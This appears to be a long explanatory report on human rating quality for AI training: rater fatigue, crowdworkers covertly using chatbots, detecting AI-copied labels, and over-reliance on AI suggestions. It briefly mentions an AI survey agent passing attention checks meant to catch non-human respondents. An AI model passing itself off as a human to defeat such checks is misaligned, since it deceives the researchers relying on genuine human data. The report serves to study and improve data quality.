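A developer could measure the effect of time pressure by randomly assigning time limits, such as 15 or 30 minutes per question, for the same kinds of gold questions. If accuracy is 85% with the longer limit and 80% with the shorter one, about 900 ratings under each limit would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming independent answers.

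### Three raters and 3,565 tweets

Slow changes in rating quality are harder to study because few projects publish the time of each rating. One exception is a dataset of tweets in Setswana, a language spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana, from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students, all native speakers, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they labeled seven batches of 500.

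Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa assumes that a person answering at random would choose each label equally often, so with five labels, raw agreement between two raters fell from about 94% to 68%. The biggest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The overall kappa of 0.76 counts as "excellent" on a conventional scale but does not show this decline.

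The students also began to give consecutive tweets the same label more often. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students were labeling automatically, without thinking about each tweet.

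Longer runs are weak evidence of autopilot, because they also depend on the mix of tweets. If tweets arrive in random order and a rater uses each label in proportion *p*ᵢ, the expected average run is roughly

$$\text{average run} \approx \frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so even a perfectly careful rater would give the same label 1.6 times in a row on average. For a batch that was 10% positive, 35% negative and 55% neutral, the average would be 1.8. A modest change in the mix of tweets could therefore account for much of the increase.

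The students also got faster, with the typical time between labels falling from about 20 seconds to under nine. But they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and they spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. The researchers conclude that speed did not predict agreement.

That conclusion probably doesn't apply to long responses. At 250 words a minute, a 20-word tweet takes about five seconds to read, so even the faster students usually had time to read everything. But a rater who spends nine seconds comparing two 500-word responses can't have read them in full.

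### Could the raters have been talking?

The strongest predictor of agreement in the study was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who labelled a tweet at about the same time shared a context, with similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. They also say the three students worked independently and could not see each other's labels. But the students could still have talked to each other, and the similar labelling times raise the suspicion that they did.

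If three people start a batch together and work separately, they soon reach different points in it. After 60 tweets, someone who takes 11 seconds per tweet is a minute behind someone who takes 10. Most of the tweets they label in the same session should then have gaps of between one minute and an hour, but the table has more than seven times as many tweets in the first row as in the second.

The students therefore seem to have gone through many tweets in step, as they would if they sat together and discussed each one. The middle rows of the table also support this. If shared mood or energy raised agreement, tweets labelled within an hour should have a higher kappa than those labelled up to a day apart, but both groups have 0.80. One of the groups has only 120 tweets, though, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Another possible explanation is a quirk in how the software recorded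 times.

If the students did confer, the figure of 0.98 mostly reflects a shared opinion rather than three independent ones. Leaving out those 901 tweets lowers the overall kappa from 0.76 to about 0.68. Conferring could also explain part of the decline in agreement. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, so agreement could have fallen because the students stopped working together, even if each remained just as careful.

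The gaps grew because the fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester. Tired or distracted students may well have rated less carefully, but agreement alone can't distinguish this from the effect of the loss of contact.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all raters finish each batch within about 48 hours, or even label the same tweets together in a live online session. A live session would probably raise agreement, but it could also let raters influence each other. Their suggestion to begin every batch with the same few tweets from training is more informative, because it lets a developer see whether each rater's labels are changing.

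### Nine million labels without a decline

A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no loss of quality over time. It analysed about nine million labels that MTurk workers produced over three to nine months. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

| Task | People | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
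| Describing parts of an image | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers' checking time fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4. By the researchers' measure, about 7% of workers on the description task and 2% on the question-writing task settled into writing bland sentences that would fit almost any picture.

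The researchers counted an answer as correct if most of the other workers who checked it agreed. This measure could miss a drift shared by all workers, so six months later they had new workers check 15,000 of the items again. The new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time, which makes a large shared drift unlikely.

The MTurk workers may have stayed accurate partly because they were under little pressure. They had two and a half hours for tasks that took about four minutes, and they could quit whenever they got tired or bored. Only about 10% were still working in the final week. The three Setswana students, by contrast, each had to label thousands of tweets while keeping up with their courses.

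The analysis could also miss tiredness within a day, because Hata and colleagues measured each person's progress as a percentage of all the tasks that person ever did. A worker who got worse every evening and recovered every morning would look stable.

To find out why workers were so consistent, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,134 people who checked image descriptions. Some had to get 96% of the hidden attention checks right to have their work accepted, and others only 70%. Half of each group could see their score and the pass mark. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference. Of the 267 people who could see the higher pass mark, 200 stopped working once their score fell below it.

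People who could see a low pass mark did not reduce their effort until they were barely passing, which is evidence against applying the earlier theorem about strategic raters too widely. However, each check took only a few seconds, so they had less to gain from cutting effort than a rater who can skip ten minutes of fact-checking.

Hata and colleagues also found that a person's average accuracy on the first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy at the end to within 3.4 percentage points on average. Guessing the group average for everyone would have been off by 6.9 points. They suggest that developers could use fewer test questions for workers who start well. The five tasks contained about 70 questions and answers, so the early score rests on more evidence than the number of tasks suggests. Relying on an early score would be risky in a project where the instructions, the length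 of the responses or the time limit later change.

### Breaks

Letting raters stop when they like may not give them enough rest. Hata and colleagues cite earlier research in which people misjudged how long they needed to recover after continuous work, and so performed worse after their breaks. They also cite a US Air Force study in which airmen's mental performance kept declining during long compulsory shifts. Neither involved comparing AI responses, but both suggest that a project should not rely only on raters to notice when they are tired.

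The Setswana team proposes an automatic warning when a rater's average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8, which could lead to a break or a calibration discussion. They did not test this rule, and it would sometimes interrupt careful raters whose batches contain many neutral tweets.

A developer could test whether breaks help by randomly assigning some raters a paid ten-minute rest after an hour while the others continue, then giving both groups comparable gold questions. Comparing raters who choose to take a break with those who don't would be misleading, because raters who are already tired are more likely to take one.

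## Raters' reliance on AI

A rater who is tired or short of time can paste both responses into a chatbot and ask which is better. The developer then pays for a person's judgment but gets a model's, which it could have bought directly for much less. Some developers supply AI help themselves, such as a list of possible mistakes beside each response, because people struggle to check long responses alone.

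If raters use AI secretly, the developer doesn't know which ratings came from a model. A developer that supplies the AI suggestions itself knows what each rater saw, but still has to find out whether the rater checked the suggestion or just accepted it.

### Use, reliance and over-reliance

A rater uses AI when they consult an AI system about an item, and relies on it to the extent that it affects their answers. A developer can measure use as the share of items on which raters consulted AI. One measure of reliance is how much more often raters agree with the AI when they see its answer than when they don't. A rater who reads every suggestion but ignores them all uses AI on every item without relying on it.

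Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's suggestion when the rater could have known it was wrong. Nobody can directly observe what a rater could have known, so *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared raters who had AI help with raters who had none. If the helped raters did worse than the others on items the AI got wrong, the study treated this as over-reliance. It measured under-reliance by how often helped raters were still wrong when the AI was right.

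In this invented example, a rater judges 100 comparisons, and the AI is right on 85 of them.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rater is right, of the 85 the AI gets right | 66 | 80 |
| Rater is right, of the 15 the AI gets wrong | 9 | 5 |
| Rater is right, of all 100 | 75 | 85 |
| Rater agrees with the AI, of all 100 | 72 | 90 |

Reliance is 18 percentage points. The rater's accuracy on items the AI gets wrong falls from 60% to 33%, so over-reliance is 27 points. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a 10-point improvement and miss that the rater no longer corrects four of the AI's mistakes.

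### The 33 to 46% estimate

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, which is laborious for a person but easy for a chatbot. They collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

They trained a text classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and summaries ChatGPT wrote for the study. The classifier labeled about 99% of test examples correctly. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, recognized only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

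The classifier gave each new summary a probability of being AI-written. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46%) had a probability above 50%, and 15 (33%) had one above 98%. The published range of 33 to 46% therefore comes from the choice of cut-off. Including the uncertainty from such a small sample widens the range to 20 to 61%.

The researchers checked the classifier's results against keystroke records. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. Another 13 contained pasted text but overlapped with the original abstract by less than 10%, so most of the text must have come from somewhere else. The classifier labelled ten of those as AI-generated even at the stricter cut-off. Both results support the estimate, but the first rests on only five summaries. A classifier that mislabelled 45% of human-written summaries as AI-generated would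 still get all five right about one time in 20.

### Requests and technical obstacles

The team's next study, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested ways to discourage AI use on the same task. It randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine groups. Some workers received an indirect request to use their own words, some a direct request not to use AI, and some neither. The researchers also made copying harder for some groups by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table gives the classifier's estimate of AI use in each group.

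| | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated AI use by over 40%. The indirect request had little effect. Some of the remaining 16% may be false alarms, since in an earlier round the classifier flagged AI use in 9% of the summaries whose writers had copied nothing.

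Workers did not reliably disclose AI use when asked afterwards. Stricter evidence, such as impossibly fast work or pasted fragments of ChatGPT's interface, identified 31 workers who had used AI, but only 11 of them admitted it.

The measures also had drawbacks. Among summaries that the classifier labeled as human-written, those from workers who had received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Disabling copy and paste may reduce the number of raters who use AI, but it also removes one of the best signs of AI use, so the remaining users may be harder to detect.

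The summaries attributed to AI kept more key terms (40% against 31%) but were much more alike. A developer who only wants good summaries might accept this similarity, but it is a bigger problem for one collecting many people's preferences, because the differences between people are part of what the developer is paying for.

### Newer estimates

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or who admitted using AI. These rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk.

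With about 50 people in each group, the gap between the platforms is too large to be chance. But 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or running several accounts. The two figures are not evidence of a trend since 2023, because writing a few sentences about drones takes less effort than summarizing a medical paper.

*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022 than in earlier ones. The earlier answers, written before chatbots became popular, show how often a detector raises false alarms.

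Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI, so they could test only how well the signs of AI use agreed with each other. Two researchers read the answers and judged which ones AI had written. The copying rules and self-reports also flagged 80% of the people the researchers suspected, but the researchers accepted 11 flagged people as genuine. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI.

Raters suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. A minimum reading time would not have caught them.

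When Xu and Malkin asked 50 other Prolific participants not to use AI, their rules flagged nobody, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked. The difference fits the 2023 result but is weak evidence on its own. On MTurk they disabled copy and paste instead. About 29% of those participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 14% had no keystroke records, perhaps because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting.

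### When the rater only clicks

A preference comparison produces no rater-written text that a classifier could flag as AI-generated. A rater can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot which response is better, and click that one. AI systems can also pass attention checks, as Westwood's survey agent did.

None of these estimates measures how often this happens, and rates for writing tasks may be a poor guide. In the drone survey, 67% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tested them, so some people may have used AI to write their longer answers and clicked carelessly through the other questions themselves.

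Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to find copied choices without any text. The developer has an AI model answer the same comparisons, then groups the comparisons by the model's answer. Within each group, it calculates a score for each rater:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agrees with a peer on the same item}) - P(\text{agrees with a peer across two different items})$$

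Suppose the model prefers response A in 100 comparisons. Careful raters agree with it on 80 of them but prefer B on the other 20, where they notice a fault that the model missed. Two careful raters who always agree match 100% of the time on the same item, and 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) when the developer compares one rater's answer on one item with the other's answer on a different item. Their score is the difference, 0.32. A rater who copies the model always answers A, which matches a careful rater 80% of the time whether the items are the same or different, so the score is 0. The method thus gives credit only for agreement that the model's answers can't explain.

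To test the method, the researchers replaced some of the raters in MultiPref, the preference dataset described earlier, with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random and others mostly gave the most common answer. The method ranked a real rater above a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65 to 70% for the alternatives and the 50% expected from random ranking.

A success rate of 85% is good for a method that uses only clicks, but too low to justify firing people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters cheat and the developer sets the cut-off so that it flags 5% of honest raters. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the developer catches about 43 cheaters and wrongly accuses 45 honest raters. The developer could reasonably use the score to decide whose work to inspect.

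Real cheats may also be harder to detect than the simulated ones, which copied GPT-4 on every item and were checked against GPT-4. When the developer checked against a different model from the one the cheats copied, the copied answers often still carried information that the check did not remove. A careful rater who shares the model's preferences would also score poorly.

### Critiques written by AI

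OpenAI explored giving raters AI help early on. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in code.

People using CriticGPT did better than people working alone but, according to Jain and colleagues, no better than CriticGPT alone. The studies also found that critics that report more of the real problems tend to invent more problems too. A person can help by rejecting the invented problems, provided they check each criticism.

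Both studies used models that are now long out of date. The question they raised is more pressing today, because readers have more reason to accept everything a critic reports when it is better than they are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation with an answer might always defer to the AI.

### Pre-filled labels

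A pre-filled label turns rating into reviewing. The AI enters an answer, and the rater either accepts or changes it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers actually controlled the suggestions and made the first three either all right or all wrong. They also randomly varied whether participants had to enter the correct figure after rejecting a wrong one, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

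People who had to supply corrections accepted more of the wrong figures, presumably because accepting a figure was less work. A developer could let raters just flag a wrong figure and have someone else correct it.

Bonuses had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Sceptics found more errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more of them. A developer who recruits only AI enthusiasts to review AI suggestions may be choosing the wrong people, though the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

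Labelling themes is more subjective than working with emissions figures, which have right answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested AI suggestions with 410 people who labelled the themes in quotations from community conversations. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw an AI model's labels, either as text (with or without a note that they came from AI) or already highlighted on the form.

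Suggestions did not save time. People without them spent 54 seconds per quotation, while those shown highlighted labels spent 66 and those shown suggestions in text spent 78. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. People with suggestions felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's.

On a subjective task, a rater who moves towards the model's label isn't necessarily making an error. But if the developer then evaluates the model against the raters' labels, the test is circular. Schroeder and colleagues found that the model's measured performance rose significantly when the answer key came from people who had seen AI suggestions. A developer that builds gold-standard questions from such labels would be marking its raters partly on their agreement with AI.

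The team also included questions on which nearly everyone agreed, to test whether people understood the task. People failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between groups. Easy questions like these probably don't reveal over-reliance well, because the AI's suggestion is usually right. A developer could instead attach a wrong suggestion to some gold questions and see which raters accept it.

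### When the AI is wrong

Of these experiments, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) covers the most tasks. Its 3,957 items come from eight datasets, whose tasks include fact-checking, spotting deception and judging whether a robot's plan is unsafe. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters as the panel's verdict.

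The researchers tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares panels without and with help.

| | Sonnet's suggested answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
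|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Change when the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Panels with help became better at confirming the model's correct answers and much worse at catching its mistakes. For Sonnet, the two effects almost cancelled out. Sonnet was right on about 65% of items, so the panels' improvement on those items added 4.8 points to overall accuracy, while their decline on the rest subtracted 5.6.

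Offering alternatives did not make raters consider them. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the correct one, raters chose the correct one only 11% of the time on a dataset about deception and 16% on one about emotional intelligence. They couldn't see the ranking, so the reasons given for the wrong answer may have been more convincing. Gemini left little for people to do on a dataset about cultural knowledge, where it had already filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions.

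The study has no record of randomly assigning people to conditions, so some of the differences may reflect who took part. The researchers also judged whether a model was right by its answer in a separate test, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web in that test but not when helping raters. Even so, accuracy fell sharply when the model was wrong, with both kinds of help.

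### Five raters who copy one assistant

Over-reliance does more damage to a panel than to a single rater. Suppose five raters are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The developer then gives them all the same assistant, which is right 85% of the time, and they copy it on every item. Each rater's accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, but the majority vote's accuracy falls from about 90% to 85% because all five now give the same answer.

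Partial copying falls in between. In the next table, each rater copies the assistant on a random share of items and judges the rest alone. The raters' own errors are unrelated to the assistant's.

| Share of items copied | One rater is right | Two raters agree | Majority of five is right | Majority is right when the assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 77% | 66% | 90% | 68% |
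| 50% | 80% | 74% | 88% | 28% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 85% | 3% |
| 100% | 85% | 100% | 85% | 0% |

A developer who monitored individual accuracy and agreement would see both improve with each row of the table, even as the panel gradually stopped correcting the assistant's mistakes and raters came to share them. Adding raters would not help, since 25 people copying one assistant are also right 85% of the time.

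The same assistant helps more if the developer hides its answers from the raters and counts it as an extra voter. Under the weights described earlier for workers of different accuracy, the assistant's vote is worth about 1.6 human votes, enough to overturn a three-to-two majority but not a four-to-one majority. The combined vote is right 93% of the time, more often than the panel or the assistant alone.

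These results depend on the assistant's assumed accuracy and on how independent the raters' errors are. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, copying it would improve the panel. If the five raters already shared most of their errors, their majority vote would be much less than 90% accurate, and they would have less independent judgment to lose by copying the assistant.

One experiment supports pooling separate answers from people and AI. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had MTurk workers and GPT-4 separately label 3,177 sentence segments from scientific papers. The best crowd-only result was 81.5% accurate, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4 alone. The best combination reached 87.5%, because the crowd was better at recognizing findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. However, only two of the eight methods for combining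 the labels beat GPT-4 alone, and a developer would need some expert labels to know which methods to use.

### Answering before seeing the AI's view

Raters can also record their own answer before the AI's suggestion appears, then decide whether to change it. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that this can reduce over-reliance. Shi and colleagues proposed it for rating work but did not test it.

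If raters answered before seeing the AI's answer, the developer could pool their independent first answers even if they later switched to the AI's. It could also measure reliance by counting how often each rater switches and how often the switch is a mistake. The main risk is that raters who know help is coming put little effort into the first answer. To discourage this, a developer could score gold questions on the first answer only.

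### Giving AI and people different items

In a Google DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues divided the work according to the AI's confidence. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses and asked whether each was accurate. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They treated its most common verdict as its answer, and the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict as its confidence.

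The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. People recruited through Prolific were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. However, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The 1.6-point gain is statistically significant but probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

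Dividing work by confidence also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The published accuracies imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences and that about 125 of these were above the cut-off, so more than half of its errors never reached a person. A developer could also send raters a random sample of the confident answers, which would at least show how common such errors are.

Shi and colleagues had much less success with this approach on their eight datasets. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's answer and the human panel's would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet without human help. But across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of help, the rules they tried did 0.3 points worse on average than whichever source was better alone, even though they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results.

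The likely reason is that the models' confidence did not distinguish well enough between their correct and incorrect answers. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 73% of the time. DeepMind's AI rater, by contrast, had a single task, and its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. A developer should therefore test the division on each kind of item before relying on it.

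### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Jain and colleagues also compared ways of using AI to help people with the 280 difficult sentences. Separate groups saw different parts of the AI's work, including its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence. One group saw none of the AI's work, and another saw AI arguments for both verdicts.

Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy over working alone. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, so there was no sign of over-reliance.

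Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. Arguments for both sides had little effect either way.

The overall benefit of showing evidence is less certain than the harm from showing reasoning with a verdict. The researchers tested nine kinds of help, and the successful one had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 19% of the time.

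They then collected more ratings from people who were shown evidence and combined them with the AI's confident answers. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using the earlier ratings from people without help. But raters from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the improvement may come from practice. In a later round, the accuracy of people without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made these more experienced raters less accurate on the difficult sentences.

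Evidence also helps raters more with checking facts than with judging taste. A quotation from a drug label can help a rater check a claim about grapefruit juice without telling them which response to choose. When a rater compares two poems, no quotation can establish which one they prefer, and an AI's comments would be hard to separate from its verdict. For comparisons of taste, it is safer to collect the raters' answers before showing them any AI opinion.

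## What AI developers have disclosed

Much of what outsiders know about developers' quality control comes from a few papers published between 2022 and 2024. The models they describe are long out of date, so the papers are best read as a record of past practice, but they show how differently companies have handled the same problem.

OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta have described their raters' work in research papers. OpenAI's is the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. Anthropic's is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by Bai, Jones and colleagues, which describes an early chatbot. DeepMind published two papers in 2022. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* covers GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations, and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human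 judgements* covers Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow written rules. Meta's are *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Project | Raters and selection | Checks and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI who did well on a screening test | Training, written instructions and a shared chat room |
| Helpful and harmless assistant (Anthropic, 2022) | US workers from MTurk and freelancers from Upwork, chosen for the quality of their conversations | Spot-checks of their writing, but no filtering by agreement |
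| GopherCite (DeepMind, 2022) | UK graduates with English as their first language, 113 of whom passed a test of agreement with the researchers | Four easy questions before each experiment, and a written reason for each choice |
| Sparrow (DeepMind, 2022) | UK graduates who were native English speakers | Tutorials, and a 75% pass mark on comprehension checks |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Raters who wrote example answers and compared responses | Instructions with categories and examples of harmful responses |
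| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Raters who compared responses from two models and could edit the better one | Analysis of the data's quality, with feedback to raters |

### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT had four parts. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses, wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. Ouyang and colleagues looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on each of the first two parts and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the third. They treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final selection subjectively from anonymized results.

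The test suited OpenAI's aim of finding people who would notice harmful output, but it revealed much less about other skills, such as spotting a false claim in a long answer about history.

DeepMind set a stricter standard for GopherCite. Its raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the better of two responses. To join a pool of "super raters", a person had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on each judgment, excluding ties. In the first round, 100 people rated 20 comparisons and 24 passed. After three more rounds, the pool had 113 members, who supplied all the training ratings.

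Twenty comparisons are too few for a cut-off as precise as 85%, which is 17 matches. If all 100 people had really agreed with the researchers on 75% of preferences, about 23 of them would have reached 17 by luck. They also had to pass on the other two judgments, which makes a lucky pass less likely, but some super raters probably matched the researchers less than 85% of the time in their later work.

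Before each new experiment, DeepMind's raters answered four easy questions, and the team discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right. About 85% passed. These questions also served as training, because raters saw the correct answers and the reasons for them afterwards.

Raters had to justify each choice in at least seven words and say which parts of the answers mattered. The second requirement was more important, because a vague reason can easily reach seven words.

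DeepMind took a majority vote of three super raters for its evaluations. On some tests it used a wider pool of new raters and collected six ratings per item, because it expected to discard some for failed checks. OpenAI had only one person label most InstructGPT comparisons, to save money. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labelling examples several times could have shown where their raters disagreed.

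### Choosing raters who write well

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic invited US workers with MTurk's "master" qualification to chat with the company's models and choose between two responses at each turn. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data, so the team evaluated only those workers, judging mainly how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. It kept a list of the workers it liked and vetted Upwork freelancers in a similar way.

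The researchers guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge responses well. They banned a few workers for very poor data but did not filter out workers who disagreed with them. They also let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make the data as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

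This avoids teaching raters the researchers' own tastes. But when 20 people supply 80% of the data, each supplies 4% on average, so one person's dislike of lists could have a noticeable effect.

Reading a worker's half of a conversation also shows little about whether they check facts. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect much fact-checking from them. Workers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, even though they could have found this out by trying the addresses.

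Bai and colleagues later compared workers' choices with their own on about 320 examples and found that the two matched about 63% of the time, which they call poor agreement. This figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. They also suspected that the examples were unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it had learned from the workers' choices. This may be because a model trained on many people's choices averages out some of their individual errors.

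The team also left out comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference. This probably removed many unstable judgments, but it also removed the evidence that some pairs were close.

### Careful raters and flawed instructions

Raters who pass every check can still reproduce a mistake in their instructions. For GopherCite, raters were told to judge answers using only the information in the rating app. The finished model supported its claims well but was no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The DeepMind researchers explain that a document can support a false answer, for example if it describes a fictional world.

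Ouyang and colleagues suspect a similar problem with InstructGPT. They had told raters to reward responses that admit uncertainty. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Comparing the raters' judgments with the researchers' own would not have exposed the problem, because the researchers wrote the instruction.

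At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether a response was potentially harmful. They dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. Instead, they asked narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

For its Sparrow chatbot, DeepMind wrote more than 20 specific rules, such as not giving medical advice and not pretending to have a body, and asked raters whether the chatbot had broken a particular one. Agreement among raters was low on some subtler rules, including the one against microaggressions, and in the middle of the range on a general rule against harm. Raters therefore agreed more on a narrow rule than on the broad one only when the narrow rule was easy to apply.

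Many of the raters who compared Sparrow's responses had never rated rule-breaking, so they may have unknowingly preferred responses that broke the rules. The researchers suggest this as one reason why Sparrow did not improve on some rules, such as those against stereotypes and insults.

Another suggested reason is that DeepMind limited how many harmful examples each rater saw, and so collected less data on those rules. Few raters reported distress. In 12 of 533 surveys on the task of provoking the chatbot, raters said it had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without harmful language. Of the 209 raters who only judged conversations, 13 said the same about their task.

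Developers can also discourage shortcuts through their choice of responses for raters to compare. In Sparrow's evaluations, raters compared three responses instead of two, because the researchers feared that raters shown one response with a quotation and one without would simply favour one type. Two of the three came from simpler versions of the chatbot, one that always searched the web and one that never did, so raters could not choose just by looking for a quotation.

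### Meta's and Nvidia's raters

Meta's instructions for Llama 2 asked raters to write answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness before helpfulness for risky prompts. OpenAI had told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data. A rater who moved between the projects would have had to reverse this priority, and would have looked unreliable to anyone who compared their work on both without seeing the instructions.

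*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta collected new preferences in each of six rounds of training. Raters saw responses from two different models, chose one, and could then improve it. Some of the data therefore contain three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

Editing gives a quality reviewer more information than a click does, because the changes show what the rater thought was wrong. But raters can also introduce errors when they edit. If a rater corrects the tone of a medical answer but introduces a wrong dose, the training data still rank the edited version first. Meta analysed the quality of the collected data and gave raters specific feedback, which could catch such errors if reviewers knew enough medicine.

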